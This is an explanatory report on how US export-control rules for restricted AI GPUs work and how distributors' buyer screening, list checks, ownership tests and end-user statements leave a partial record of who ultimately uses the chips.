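# Export-compliance screening by electronics distributors as a record of who buys restricted GPUs

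## Restricted GPUs, the companies that sell them and the US export rules

Export-compliance screening is the checks a company runs on a buyer before it sends controlled goods abroad. In the United States these cover, among many other goods, the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a government licence to send such chips to China and some other countries, and sellers do much of the work of spotting forbidden buyers. They compare customers' names with government lists, ask about unusual orders, often collect signed statements of who will use the chips, and keep the paperwork for years. The checks are meant to prevent certain sales, but they also leave a record of who bought the chips, scattered across the files of many private companies. How well that record identifies the final user depends a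 good deal on how GPUs are sold and resold on the way to a data center, and on which of those sales the law treats as exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern commercial products that also have military uses ("dual-use" goods). A restricted GPU is a GPU, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence for at least some destinations or buyers because of its computing performance. In its newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS again explains that it restricts these chips because it fears foreign governments could use models trained on them to develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation.

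### How a GPU reaches its user

Nvidia designs most of the restricted GPUs, and contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Nvidia sells data-center GPUs mostly to server builders, who typically mount eight of them in one machine. For gaming cards, it sells the bare chip to card makers such as Asus and MSI, who add memory, a circuit board and a cooler and sell the finished card under their own brand.

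Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Others buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers that buy from chip or server makers and rarely deal with end customers directly. They sell to resellers, who sell to the end customers. Only a few distributors are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

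A GPU may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller, perhaps a second reseller, and finally the company that uses it. Each seller knows its own customer, but it knows mainly what that customer chooses to tell it about anyone further down the chain. A distributor's files are convenient for an investigator because there are few distributors and each handles many orders, but the buyer named in them is usually a reseller.

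### Which chips the rules cover

BIS gives each kind of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which tells the exporter which controls apply. The two that matter most for GPUs are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, such as servers. Some products already have another ECCN for a different reason, such as encryption. If they also meet the computing thresholds, they go into a paragraph of that ECCN ending in ".z", and exporters treat them much like products under 3A090 or 4A090. BIS issued the first version of these controls on October 7, 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) revised them and divided 3A090 into a stronger class, 3A090.a, and a weaker one, 3A090.b.

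The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Makers already count both in the speeds they advertise, so in practice one multiplies the advertised figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

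Nvidia's headline speeds usually assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Under the EAR, only "dense" arithmetic, which skips nothing, counts, so a headline speed that assumes sparsity must be halved before applying the rules.

Take the H200, a data-center GPU that will come up again below. Nvidia's specifications give 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold for 3A090.a is 4,800, so the H200 exceeds it more than three times over. (At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the answer comes out the same.)

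The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2022, exceeds the threshold by a much smaller margin. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations per second, again with sparsity. The dense 8-bit figure is 660.6 trillion, and 660.6 × 8 gives a TPP of about 5,285, roughly 10 per cent over the threshold. This puts a product for home computers in the same class as the H200. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, also exceeds the threshold.

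A data-center chip also falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This test is meant to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers are subject only to the 4,800 TPP threshold, so a GPU's classification depends partly on how its maker markets it.

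Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in each item they want to export, according to the regulation text reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile. A server with eight H200s has a total TPP of 126,656.

### What counts as an export

The EAR distinguish exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so it can occur when a different company takes over a server, even if the server isn't moved.

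A sale by a distributor in California to a reseller in Texas is not an export, because nothing leaves the country, and it is not an in-country transfer, which by definition happens only abroad. The distributor therefore needs no licence, whether the order is for one gaming card or a thousand H200s. Even a US subsidiary of a Chinese company can buy restricted GPUs for use in the United States, because the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers covers only destinations outside the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If the Texas reseller later ships the GPUs to Hong Kong, the reseller becomes the exporter and must get the licence.

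However, the EAR forbid anyone to sell, finance, store or forward covered goods if they know that a violation has happened or is about to happen. A distributor who knows that the Texas reseller plans to ship to China without a licence therefore breaks the rules by selling to it, even though the sale is domestic.

Much therefore depends on the word "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly. It covers positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen, as well as awareness that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller who suspects the answer and deliberately avoids asking is in roughly the same position as one who was told.

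Under this standard, as Avellar and Grunewald describe the law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them, meaning to send them to a user or destination other than the authorised or declared one. Sellers may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, and they must inquire when an order raises red flags. But a seller who asked, got a plausible answer and had no reason to doubt it has usually done what the law requires, even if the answer was false. Some violations do not require knowledge, however. A company that ships an H200 to China without a licence has broken the rules even if it believed the paperwork was in order.

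A restricted GPU stays under the EAR wherever it goes and whoever owns it, even though the seller's liability may stop at the first resale. A Singaporean reseller who sends the GPU on to China therefore needs a US licence, just as an American one would. Avellar and Grunewald quote the phrase officials use for this, "the law follows the goods". Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain foreign-made items that never enter the United States, because US technology or software went into making them. Without that rule, a GPU that TSMC made in Taiwan and a server builder shipped from there to Southeast Asia would be largely outside BIS's authority.

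The export rules are harder to enforce abroad. BIS can on its own impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but a criminal case needs an indictment by the Justice Department and, if the defendant is overseas, usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald also doubt that anyone can practically trace chips once a foreign company owns them, unless its government has agreed to cooperate, because tracing requires the company's records and possibly a visit to its premises.

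### Where a licence is needed now

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 covers countries of missile-technology concern, including several Gulf states, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but Macau as a separate destination. The table shows the rules for a data-center GPU such as the H200 as of December 2026.

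| Destination or buyer | Licence position |
| --- | --- |
| Buyer inside the United States | No licence |
| China and Macau | Licence; case-by-case review for some chips shipped from the United States, otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Other D:5 countries | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, located in some other foreign country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
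| D:1 and D:4 countries | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, unless the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| Most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | No licence, unless the particular buyer or use triggers one |

Some of these restrictions have exceptions for named buyers. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, in CustomsMobile's text current to August 2026, lists recipients in the United Arab Emirates that may take delivery without a licence: the country's government agencies, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American firms including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The authorisation for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

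Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny any application to send data-center GPUs to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 (TPP 15,832) and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's later B200 (TPP roughly 36,000) does not.

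The conditions are strict. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must certify that exports will not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory headquartered there must test a sample. The application must describe the recipient's physical security and how it vets its own customers. It must also list any remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, China, Macau or one of six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

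An approved H200 shipment thus comes with more information about its users than almost any other GPU sale. But the policy covers only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, and for Chinese companies' purchases in third countries. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

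The five countries in the table are a more recent addition. The November 2026 chip rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for them because, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting colleagues. A seller that relies on the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers owes BIS a report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an international law firm, notes that the same rule restores the older licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. (Anyone looking up the text should know that it says "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules said "artificial intelligence", because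 of an executive order.)

The rule greatly changes the paper trail. Until mid-November, an exporter could send H200s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent without applying to BIS first. The government received a short customs filing, and whatever the buyer had said about its plans stayed in the seller's files. Now the seller has to apply, and BIS sees who the proposed end user is before the goods leave. Shipments made before the rule, including those in the court cases so far, left only the customs filing and the seller's own files.

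The November rule also covers rented computing power. For years, a Chinese firm that could not import H200s could lawfully use them over the internet in someone else's data center. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

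The new control applies to the hardware and still does not treat remote access as an export. An exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a licence if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. That is equivalent to 758 H200s, or about 95 eight-GPU servers, which is small for an AI data center. Morrison Foerster points out that sites networked to work as one count together, and that the control applies worldwide. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that starts with European customers and then takes on a big Chinese one may need a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale.

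Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks run, are exempt. Data centers that were already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable", so the dispute over past rentals will probably continue.

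Rental makes it harder to tell who the end user is. A seller's file may correctly name the data-center operator that owns the GPUs but omit the company whose models run on them. The November rule requires sellers to look into that company too, at least for large volumes.

### Gaming cards and the NAC exception

The RTX 4090 has the same export classification as the H200, but the export rules treat it differently. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the transaction meets set terms, and two of these exceptions cover gaming cards. Both predate the AI Diffusion Rule, which created its own licence exceptions, and the November rule removed most of those. The first of the two is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, last updated in November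 2024, NAC allows exports and reexports to Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered in them. It excludes chips in the 3A090.a class that their makers design or market for data centers, so the H200 is ineligible and the RTX 4090 is eligible. Other rules prevent exporters from using NAC for embargoed countries such as Russia and Iran.

The exporter has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first and wait for an authorisation number. The notification gives the card's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet showing how the maker markets it. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits each notification to one ultimate consignee and one end user, and doesn't allow a distributor to be a party. These terms suit a Chinese company that wants a known number of cards for its own offices, but hardly suit ordinary retail, where a wholesaler imports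 a container of cards without knowing who will buy them. NAC notifications are therefore good evidence about a few declared users, but not about the wider trade in gaming cards.

The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), needs no notice. It covers shipments to D:1 and D:4 countries that are not also in D:5 and, according to the Federal Register, in-country transfers within China and Macau. A card that entered China properly under NAC, with one named end user, can later be transferred to someone else there without anyone notifying BIS.

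## Checking buyers against government lists

Before a distributor sends a GPU abroad, it normally does denied-party screening, which means comparing the names in the transaction with government lists of restricted persons and companies. This screening adds fairly little for shipments to China, because the seller has to apply to BIS or notify it anyway, and BIS will check the buyer. It matters more for countries such as Germany and Japan, where a seller can ship an H200 without contacting BIS unless the buyer or use is a problem.

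The EAR forbid dealings with certain parties but do not prescribe a screening procedure. They do not require particular software or a schedule, and they set no standard for how similar two names must be before someone reviews the match. A company could screen no one without breaking a rule, as long as it never dealt with a listed party, but it is liable for any unlicensed sale that its screening misses, however good the system.

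Coastal PVA Technology, a California maker of brushes used in chip factories, did not check its buyers against government lists, according to the sanctions-research firm Kharon (2026). It sold brushes to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, partly through distributors. SMIC has been on a BIS list since 2020. Coastal had no formal export-compliance procedures, and a senior executive told BIS that the company had not known the sales were forbidden. Coastal settled in 2026 for more than $1.5 million.

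### The lists

Five lists matter most to a GPU seller.

| List | Who is on it | Consequence for a seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List (BIS) | Foreign companies, institutes and people that US agencies consider a security or foreign-policy risk | Licence for the goods named in the entry, often everything under the EAR |
| Denied Persons List (BIS) | People and firms, some of them American, that BIS has barred from exporting, usually after a violation | No taking part in export transactions with them |
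| Unverified List (BIS) | Foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm, typically because officials could not complete an end-use check | No licence exceptions; the buyer must sign a statement before the seller ships goods that need no licence |
| Military End-User List (BIS) | Foreign parties that BIS has identified as military users | Licence for specified goods |
| Specially Designated Nationals List (Treasury) | People and organisations under US sanctions | Americans may generally not deal with them at all |

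Exporters can always apply for a licence to supply a buyer on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), though it generally presumes that it will refuse. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the list. The committee needs a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau. A company stays off the list until the agencies have noticed it, collected evidence and voted.

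The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, merges the five lists with several smaller ones into the Consolidated Screening List, which anyone can search online or download for free. Large distributors usually feed it into commercial software that also covers foreign governments' lists. A sale can be unlawful even if the search finds no match. The Military End-User List, for instance, is not exhaustive, and a seller who knows that an unlisted buyer is a military user may still need a licence.

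### From a name to a decision

Sellers screen the purchaser, the ultimate consignee, the end user if they have its name, and intermediaries such as the freight forwarder. Many also screen the bank that pays. The Entity List's licence requirement applies if the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee, or the end user, so sellers need to check more than the customer who places the order.

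Most companies check a customer when it opens an account, when it places an order, and again just before the goods ship. They also recheck all their customers whenever a list changes. A server order can take months to fill, and BIS usually makes additions to the Entity List effective on publication, so a buyer that was clear when it ordered may be on the list by the time the order is ready to ship.

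If the software finds a possible match, it holds the order and an analyst compares other details, such as the address, country, registration number and line of business. If these clearly differ, the analyst releases the order. Otherwise, the order goes to a compliance officer or lawyer, who may question the buyer, refuse the sale or apply for a licence. In a well-run company, sales staff cannot release a held order.

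The screening log typically records the names searched, the date, the list version, any match score, the decision, the reason for it and who made it. This gives investigators useful evidence of whom the seller believed it was dealing with on a given day. If the reseller never named its customer, however, the log includes the reseller and the forwarder but not the end user.

### Matching names and addresses

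A Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese characters and can be written in Latin letters in several ways. Exact matching would miss most of these versions, so screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar each pair of names is and reports the pairs above a chosen threshold.

One simple score counts the fewest single-letter changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a letter) that turn one name into the other:

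similarity = 100 × (1 − changes ÷ letters in the longer name)

Suppose the Entity List included an invented company, Shenzhen Xinghe Computing Co., Ltd. The software first removes the city, the legal form and the spaces, which leaves "xinghecomputing", 15 letters. An order then arrives from "Hsingho Computing", the same company under an older romanisation. Turning "x" into "hs" takes two changes and turning "e" into "o" takes one. The longer name has 16 letters, so the score is 100 × (1 − 3/16), or about 81. The table gives the scores for some other possible customers.

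| Name on the order | Who it is | Score | Threshold 90 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xing He Computing | The listed company, spaced differently | 100 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Xinhe Computing | An unrelated company | 93 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Hsingho Computing | The listed company, older romanisation | 81 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
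| Galaxy Computing | The listed company, name translated | 60 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Harbor Computing | An unrelated company | 60 | Cleared | Cleared | False alarm |

With the threshold at 90, the software stops Xinhe, an unrelated company, and misses the listed company under two of its names. Lowering the threshold to 80 catches the older romanisation. Catching the translated name requires a threshold of 60, which also stops every company whose name is a six-letter word followed by "Computing". No threshold separates the listed company's names from unrelated ones here, because Xinhe scores higher than the older romanisation.

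Commercial products use better scores than this one. They may give less weight to common words like "Computing", compare how names sound, and store known aliases. The trade-off remains, however, and is largely about staff time. If a distributor has 40,000 accounts and one per cent of them trigger a false alarm, someone has to read 400 cases after each full rerun. People who clear hundreds of false alarms tend to spend less time on each one.

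The best remedy is to get the name in Chinese characters, which stay the same however they are romanised. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls practitioner whom Kharon interviewed, said that until recently exporters could require Chinese distributors to disclose their end users' full Chinese names and any English ones. The characters help only if the list entry or the software vendor's data also includes them.

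Sellers also match addresses, since a company can change its name more easily than its premises. Some Entity List entries consist of an address alone, and the licence requirement covers any company operating there. Address matching also produces false alarms, because one Hong Kong office can be the registered address of many unrelated companies.

One example is Aivres, a California server builder that by most accounts is owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker the US government blacklisted in 2023. The New York Times found that Inspur's California operation then changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. A search for "Inspur" would miss a customer called Aivres, but a supplier that compared the customer's address with its own old files would have found the connection.

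### The 50 percent rule

Checking names and addresses will not identify an unlisted company that belongs to a listed one. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that for years BIS applied Entity List restrictions only to the listed company and to parts of it that were not legally distinct, such as branch offices. A separately incorporated subsidiary was not automatically covered, even if the listed company owned all of it.

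The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) changed this at the end of September 2025. Any foreign company is now subject to the restrictions if one or more Entity List companies own at least 50 per cent of it. The rule combines their stakes, so it applies to a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. It also covers companies owned by listed military end users and by certain sanctioned parties. BIS designed the rule to match long-standing Treasury practice (Federal Register, 2025). Under the Treasury's method, control passes down the chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C counts too, although the listed company's economic share of C is only a quarter.

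Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New "50 Percent Rule"* says that the rule does not apply to affiliates of parties on the Unverified List or under denial orders, or to US companies owned by listed ones. The alert also quotes BIS as saying that the rule creates "an affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a foreign buyer, but cannot determine how much, must resolve the question before going ahead, for example by applying for a licence.

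The BIS 50 percent rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) then prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the older "legally distinct" standard therefore applies to affiliates of Entity List companies, while the Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctioned parties remains in force. Sellers have had to decide whether to keep paying for ownership research that BIS might require again within weeks.

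### The headquarters test

A different ownership test is in force for restricted GPUs. Sales to a buyer abroad require a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, whether or not anyone in the corporate family is on a list. This test covers a Singapore subsidiary of an obscure Shenzhen start-up, which the 50 percent rule would not cover even if BIS revived it.

BIS introduced this requirement on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved most of it to another section of the EAR, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that it did. The same guidance let legitimate data-center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice.

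It is uncertain how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries abroad in the intervening year. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, cites a single anonymous chip-industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands, so the estimate deserves little weight. But if sellers believed for a year that they didn't need a licence, they had less reason to ask who owned the buyer, and their files from that year probably contain less information about ownership.

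The test also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which can be unclear. After BIS corrected its chip rules in April 2024, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that BIS had given no guidance on how to determine this. If a group founded in Shenzhen moves its head office but not its engineers to Singapore, the seller has to judge where the group is headquartered and should record its reasons.

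The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owner, the person or company at the top of the chain of holding companies (Wise 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). The Bureau of Industry and Security goes further in its November 2026 chip rule. Under the rule's new control on data centers, chip exporters and data-center operators must investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. That inquiry should reveal a 20 per cent Chinese stake even if the stake triggers no licence requirement. This duty to investigate is the closest the rules come to prescribing a check, though they leave the method to the seller.

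### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News reported on 25 November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners (*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*). C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates sanctions evasion, did the analysis for CBS, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026).

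One of the two is RiCloud AI, a data-center company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen, and Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by China's military. RiCloud is an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to high-end GPUs and technical support. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud obtained partner status about ten weeks after it was incorporated. Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings.

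Those sales can be legal because the headquarters test does not apply within the United States. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) notes that American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. A supplier could therefore screen RiCloud properly, learn who owned it, and still sell to it legally.

In 2026, RiCloud agreed to lease some of its capacity, 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky, for $120 million. Deutscher puts Agencia's profit the year before at $609,000, so the contract is worth nearly 200 times that. A whisky importer will pass any list check, but a person who read the contract would want to know who was going to use the servers, which the lists don't show.

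The second company, Aivres, exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to New York Times figures that several of these accounts repeat. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List, and its ownership is disputed. Deutscher calls it an Inspur subsidiary. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held only 33 percent, according to Asia Times, which adds that an Inspur company's annual report for 2023 had stopped mentioning Aivres. A 33 percent stake would be too small to trigger the 50 percent rule, but Aivres would not be covered even if Inspur owned all of it, because the rule excludes US companies.

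The investigation also covered Topmost, a company with reported links to a California businessman recently indicted on charges of smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. As with the other two, the relevant information was in corporate filings, court papers and websites, which name screening does not use.

The Aivres exports also show how late a listing can come. Kommersant, citing the New York Times, names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud computing in Malaysia to Chinese customers including Alibaba. The US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in the week of the CBS report, according to Faisal, so anyone who screened the name during the previous two years would have found no match.

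A new company can pass these checks even more easily, since it has no history and perhaps no listed owner. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 organisations, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries as well as army units and universities. Its publisher, WireScreen, sells data on Chinese companies and so has an interest in the conclusion that sellers need more of it. But many corporate registers do omit the true owner, and a listed shareholder may be holding the shares for somebody else. A buyer can also name a false end user, as one did to Lenovo's compliance team, according to The Wire China.

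### Beijing's orders and the names of end users

Much of the missing information is in China, and Chinese companies now have a legal reason to be careful about supplying it. On 2 May 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese companies and individuals from complying with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries that the US accuses of trading with Iran. It was the first such order under rules dating from 2021. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China.

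Read literally, the order does not concern GPUs. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners calls it relatively narrow because it blocks only the sanctions on the five named companies. But in 2026 China also adopted broader regulations against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. Possible penalties include fines, limits on leaving the country and restrictions on sending data abroad, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. A Chinese distributor might reasonably worry about these penalties when deciding whether to give an American supplier its customer list.

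Fisher-Owens told Kharon that such transparency had become "a real tough question". He expected some Chinese companies to keep cooperating because they care more about pleasing their American or European suppliers, but thought it would get harder. This is one practitioner's forecast, made soon after the order and not based on a count of refusals.

For restricted GPUs, the direct effect is probably small. A seller that wants to ship an H200 to China has to name the recipient in its licence application, so a distributor that refuses to name one loses the sale. The effect is likely to be larger when, for example, a buyer in Germany may have a parent company in Shenzhen. The seller then needs facts about the parent to apply the headquarters test, and the people who have those facts are in China.

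Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the refinery order as a conflict for banks, insurers and other businesses with operations in China, because they cannot satisfy both governments. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* suggests asking the Chinese ministry for an exemption or the US Treasury for a licence. Either might help a bank with a frozen payment, but a GPU seller that doesn't know who owns its customer or who will use the GPUs still has to get that information from the customer or turn down the order.

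## End-user statements and the duty to question them

Sellers usually get this information from an end-user statement, a signed declaration by the buyer of who will use the goods, where and for what. Most of the EAR's requirements for these statements are in Part 748, which covers licence applications, so a sale that needs no licence usually needs no statement either, unless the buyer is on the Unverified List. Many distributors ask for one anyway, using their own forms.

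### Which statements the rules require

The table draws on BIS's *Part 748*, as of May 2026, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as of August. The November 2026 chip rule also amends Part 748, so an exporter should recheck the details before relying on them.

| Document | Who signs it | When a GPU seller needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese end-user statement | The importer and an official of China's Ministry of Commerce | Licence applications for mainland China, for computers of any value and for other licensed goods worth more than $50,000 in total |
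| Form BIS-711, or a company letter with the same content | The ultimate consignee and the purchaser | Only if BIS asks for it in a particular case, or in place of the Chinese statement for spare parts worth up to $75,000 |
| Purchase order or equivalent contract | Buyer and seller | Licence applications for GPUs in the 3A090.a class and servers containing them |
| H200 certifications | The licence applicant | Applications for case-by-case review for China or Macau |
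| Distributor's own form | The buyer, sometimes also the end user | Whenever the distributor asks |

The general requirement for BIS-711, the "Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser", covers only a category of military goods called "600 Series Major Defense Equipment", so it does not extend to GPUs. But the form's signing rules are stricter than those of many private forms. The signatory must personally know the facts, have authority to bind the company and control what happens to the goods, and may not delegate the signature. Nobody may alter the statement afterwards. If the facts or the buyer's intentions change, the buyer must promptly send a new one.

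The Chinese statement lists the importer, exporter, end user, end use, and the quantity and value of the goods. The seller can apply to BIS before the statement arrives but cannot ship without it. Hong Kong is exempt, and so are applications for encryption goods under ECCN 5A002. Read literally, the encryption exemption would cover some GPU servers. The ministry's seal shows that the Chinese government knows about the import, but it is weak evidence that the named company will use the servers. BIS treats any such document as only one factor in its decision.

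The purchase order can be conditional on the licence, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered, so a seller can't easily get a large licence before finding buyers. The purchase-order requirement may have changed or ended in November, because the next paragraph of CustomsMobile's text refers to national TPP allocations, a feature of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS has now rescinded. Applications for high-performance computers going to certain countries also need a security plan signed by the end user.

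For H200s going to China, the applicant has to vouch for much more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), the applicant must describe how the recipient vets its own customers and confirm that the chips will not go to forbidden parties or military uses. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that the recipient will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users unknown to BIS. An American exporter can get the recipient to promise this but can hardly monitor a data center in China to check. The law firm expected licences for "any exporters with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

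A seller applying to BIS must disclose what it knows, even if the buyer has signed a statement. If the buyer's form names a university but the seller has heard that a defence company will use the servers, the seller must disclose that too.

### Distributors' own forms and resale clauses

Distributors write their own statements for sales that need no licence, and usually for licensed ones too. A short form may require little more than the end user's name and a promise not to break export law. A longer one requires details of owners, installation sites and remote users. Many distributors also put export terms in their standard conditions of sale, so a customer accepts them by ordering.

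A resale clause typically forbids the buyer to send the goods to embargoed countries or listed parties and requires the buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers. The second requirement is called a flow-down clause. If a distributor sells to a reseller, which sells to a second reseller, each of them may hold a promise from its own customer, but the distributor does not automatically see the promises further down the chain. If the distributor learns that its reseller has broken the clause, it can cancel later orders or sue.

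BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) suggests what an end-user statement for restricted GPUs should contain. The suggestions are optional, and BIS says they need not replace forms that already work. The table goes through a statement that follows them.

| Field | Who fills it in | What the seller can check | What rests on the buyer's word |
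| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer's name, address, business and website | Buyer | Company register, business licence, government lists | Whether the buyer is acting for someone else |
| Plan for the goods: use, stock, resale or rental | Buyer | Whether the plan fits the buyer's business and past orders | What it really intends |
| End user's name and address | Buyer, often at second hand | Whether the company exists and, if the seller calls it, whether it expects the goods | Whether it will receive them |
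| Delivery and installation addresses | Buyer | Maps, leases, the data center's operator, a visit | Whether the goods will stay there |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent of the buyer and end user | Buyer | Registers, accounts, ownership databases | Hidden owners and side agreements |
| Goods and ECCNs | Usually the seller | All of it, from its own records | Nothing |
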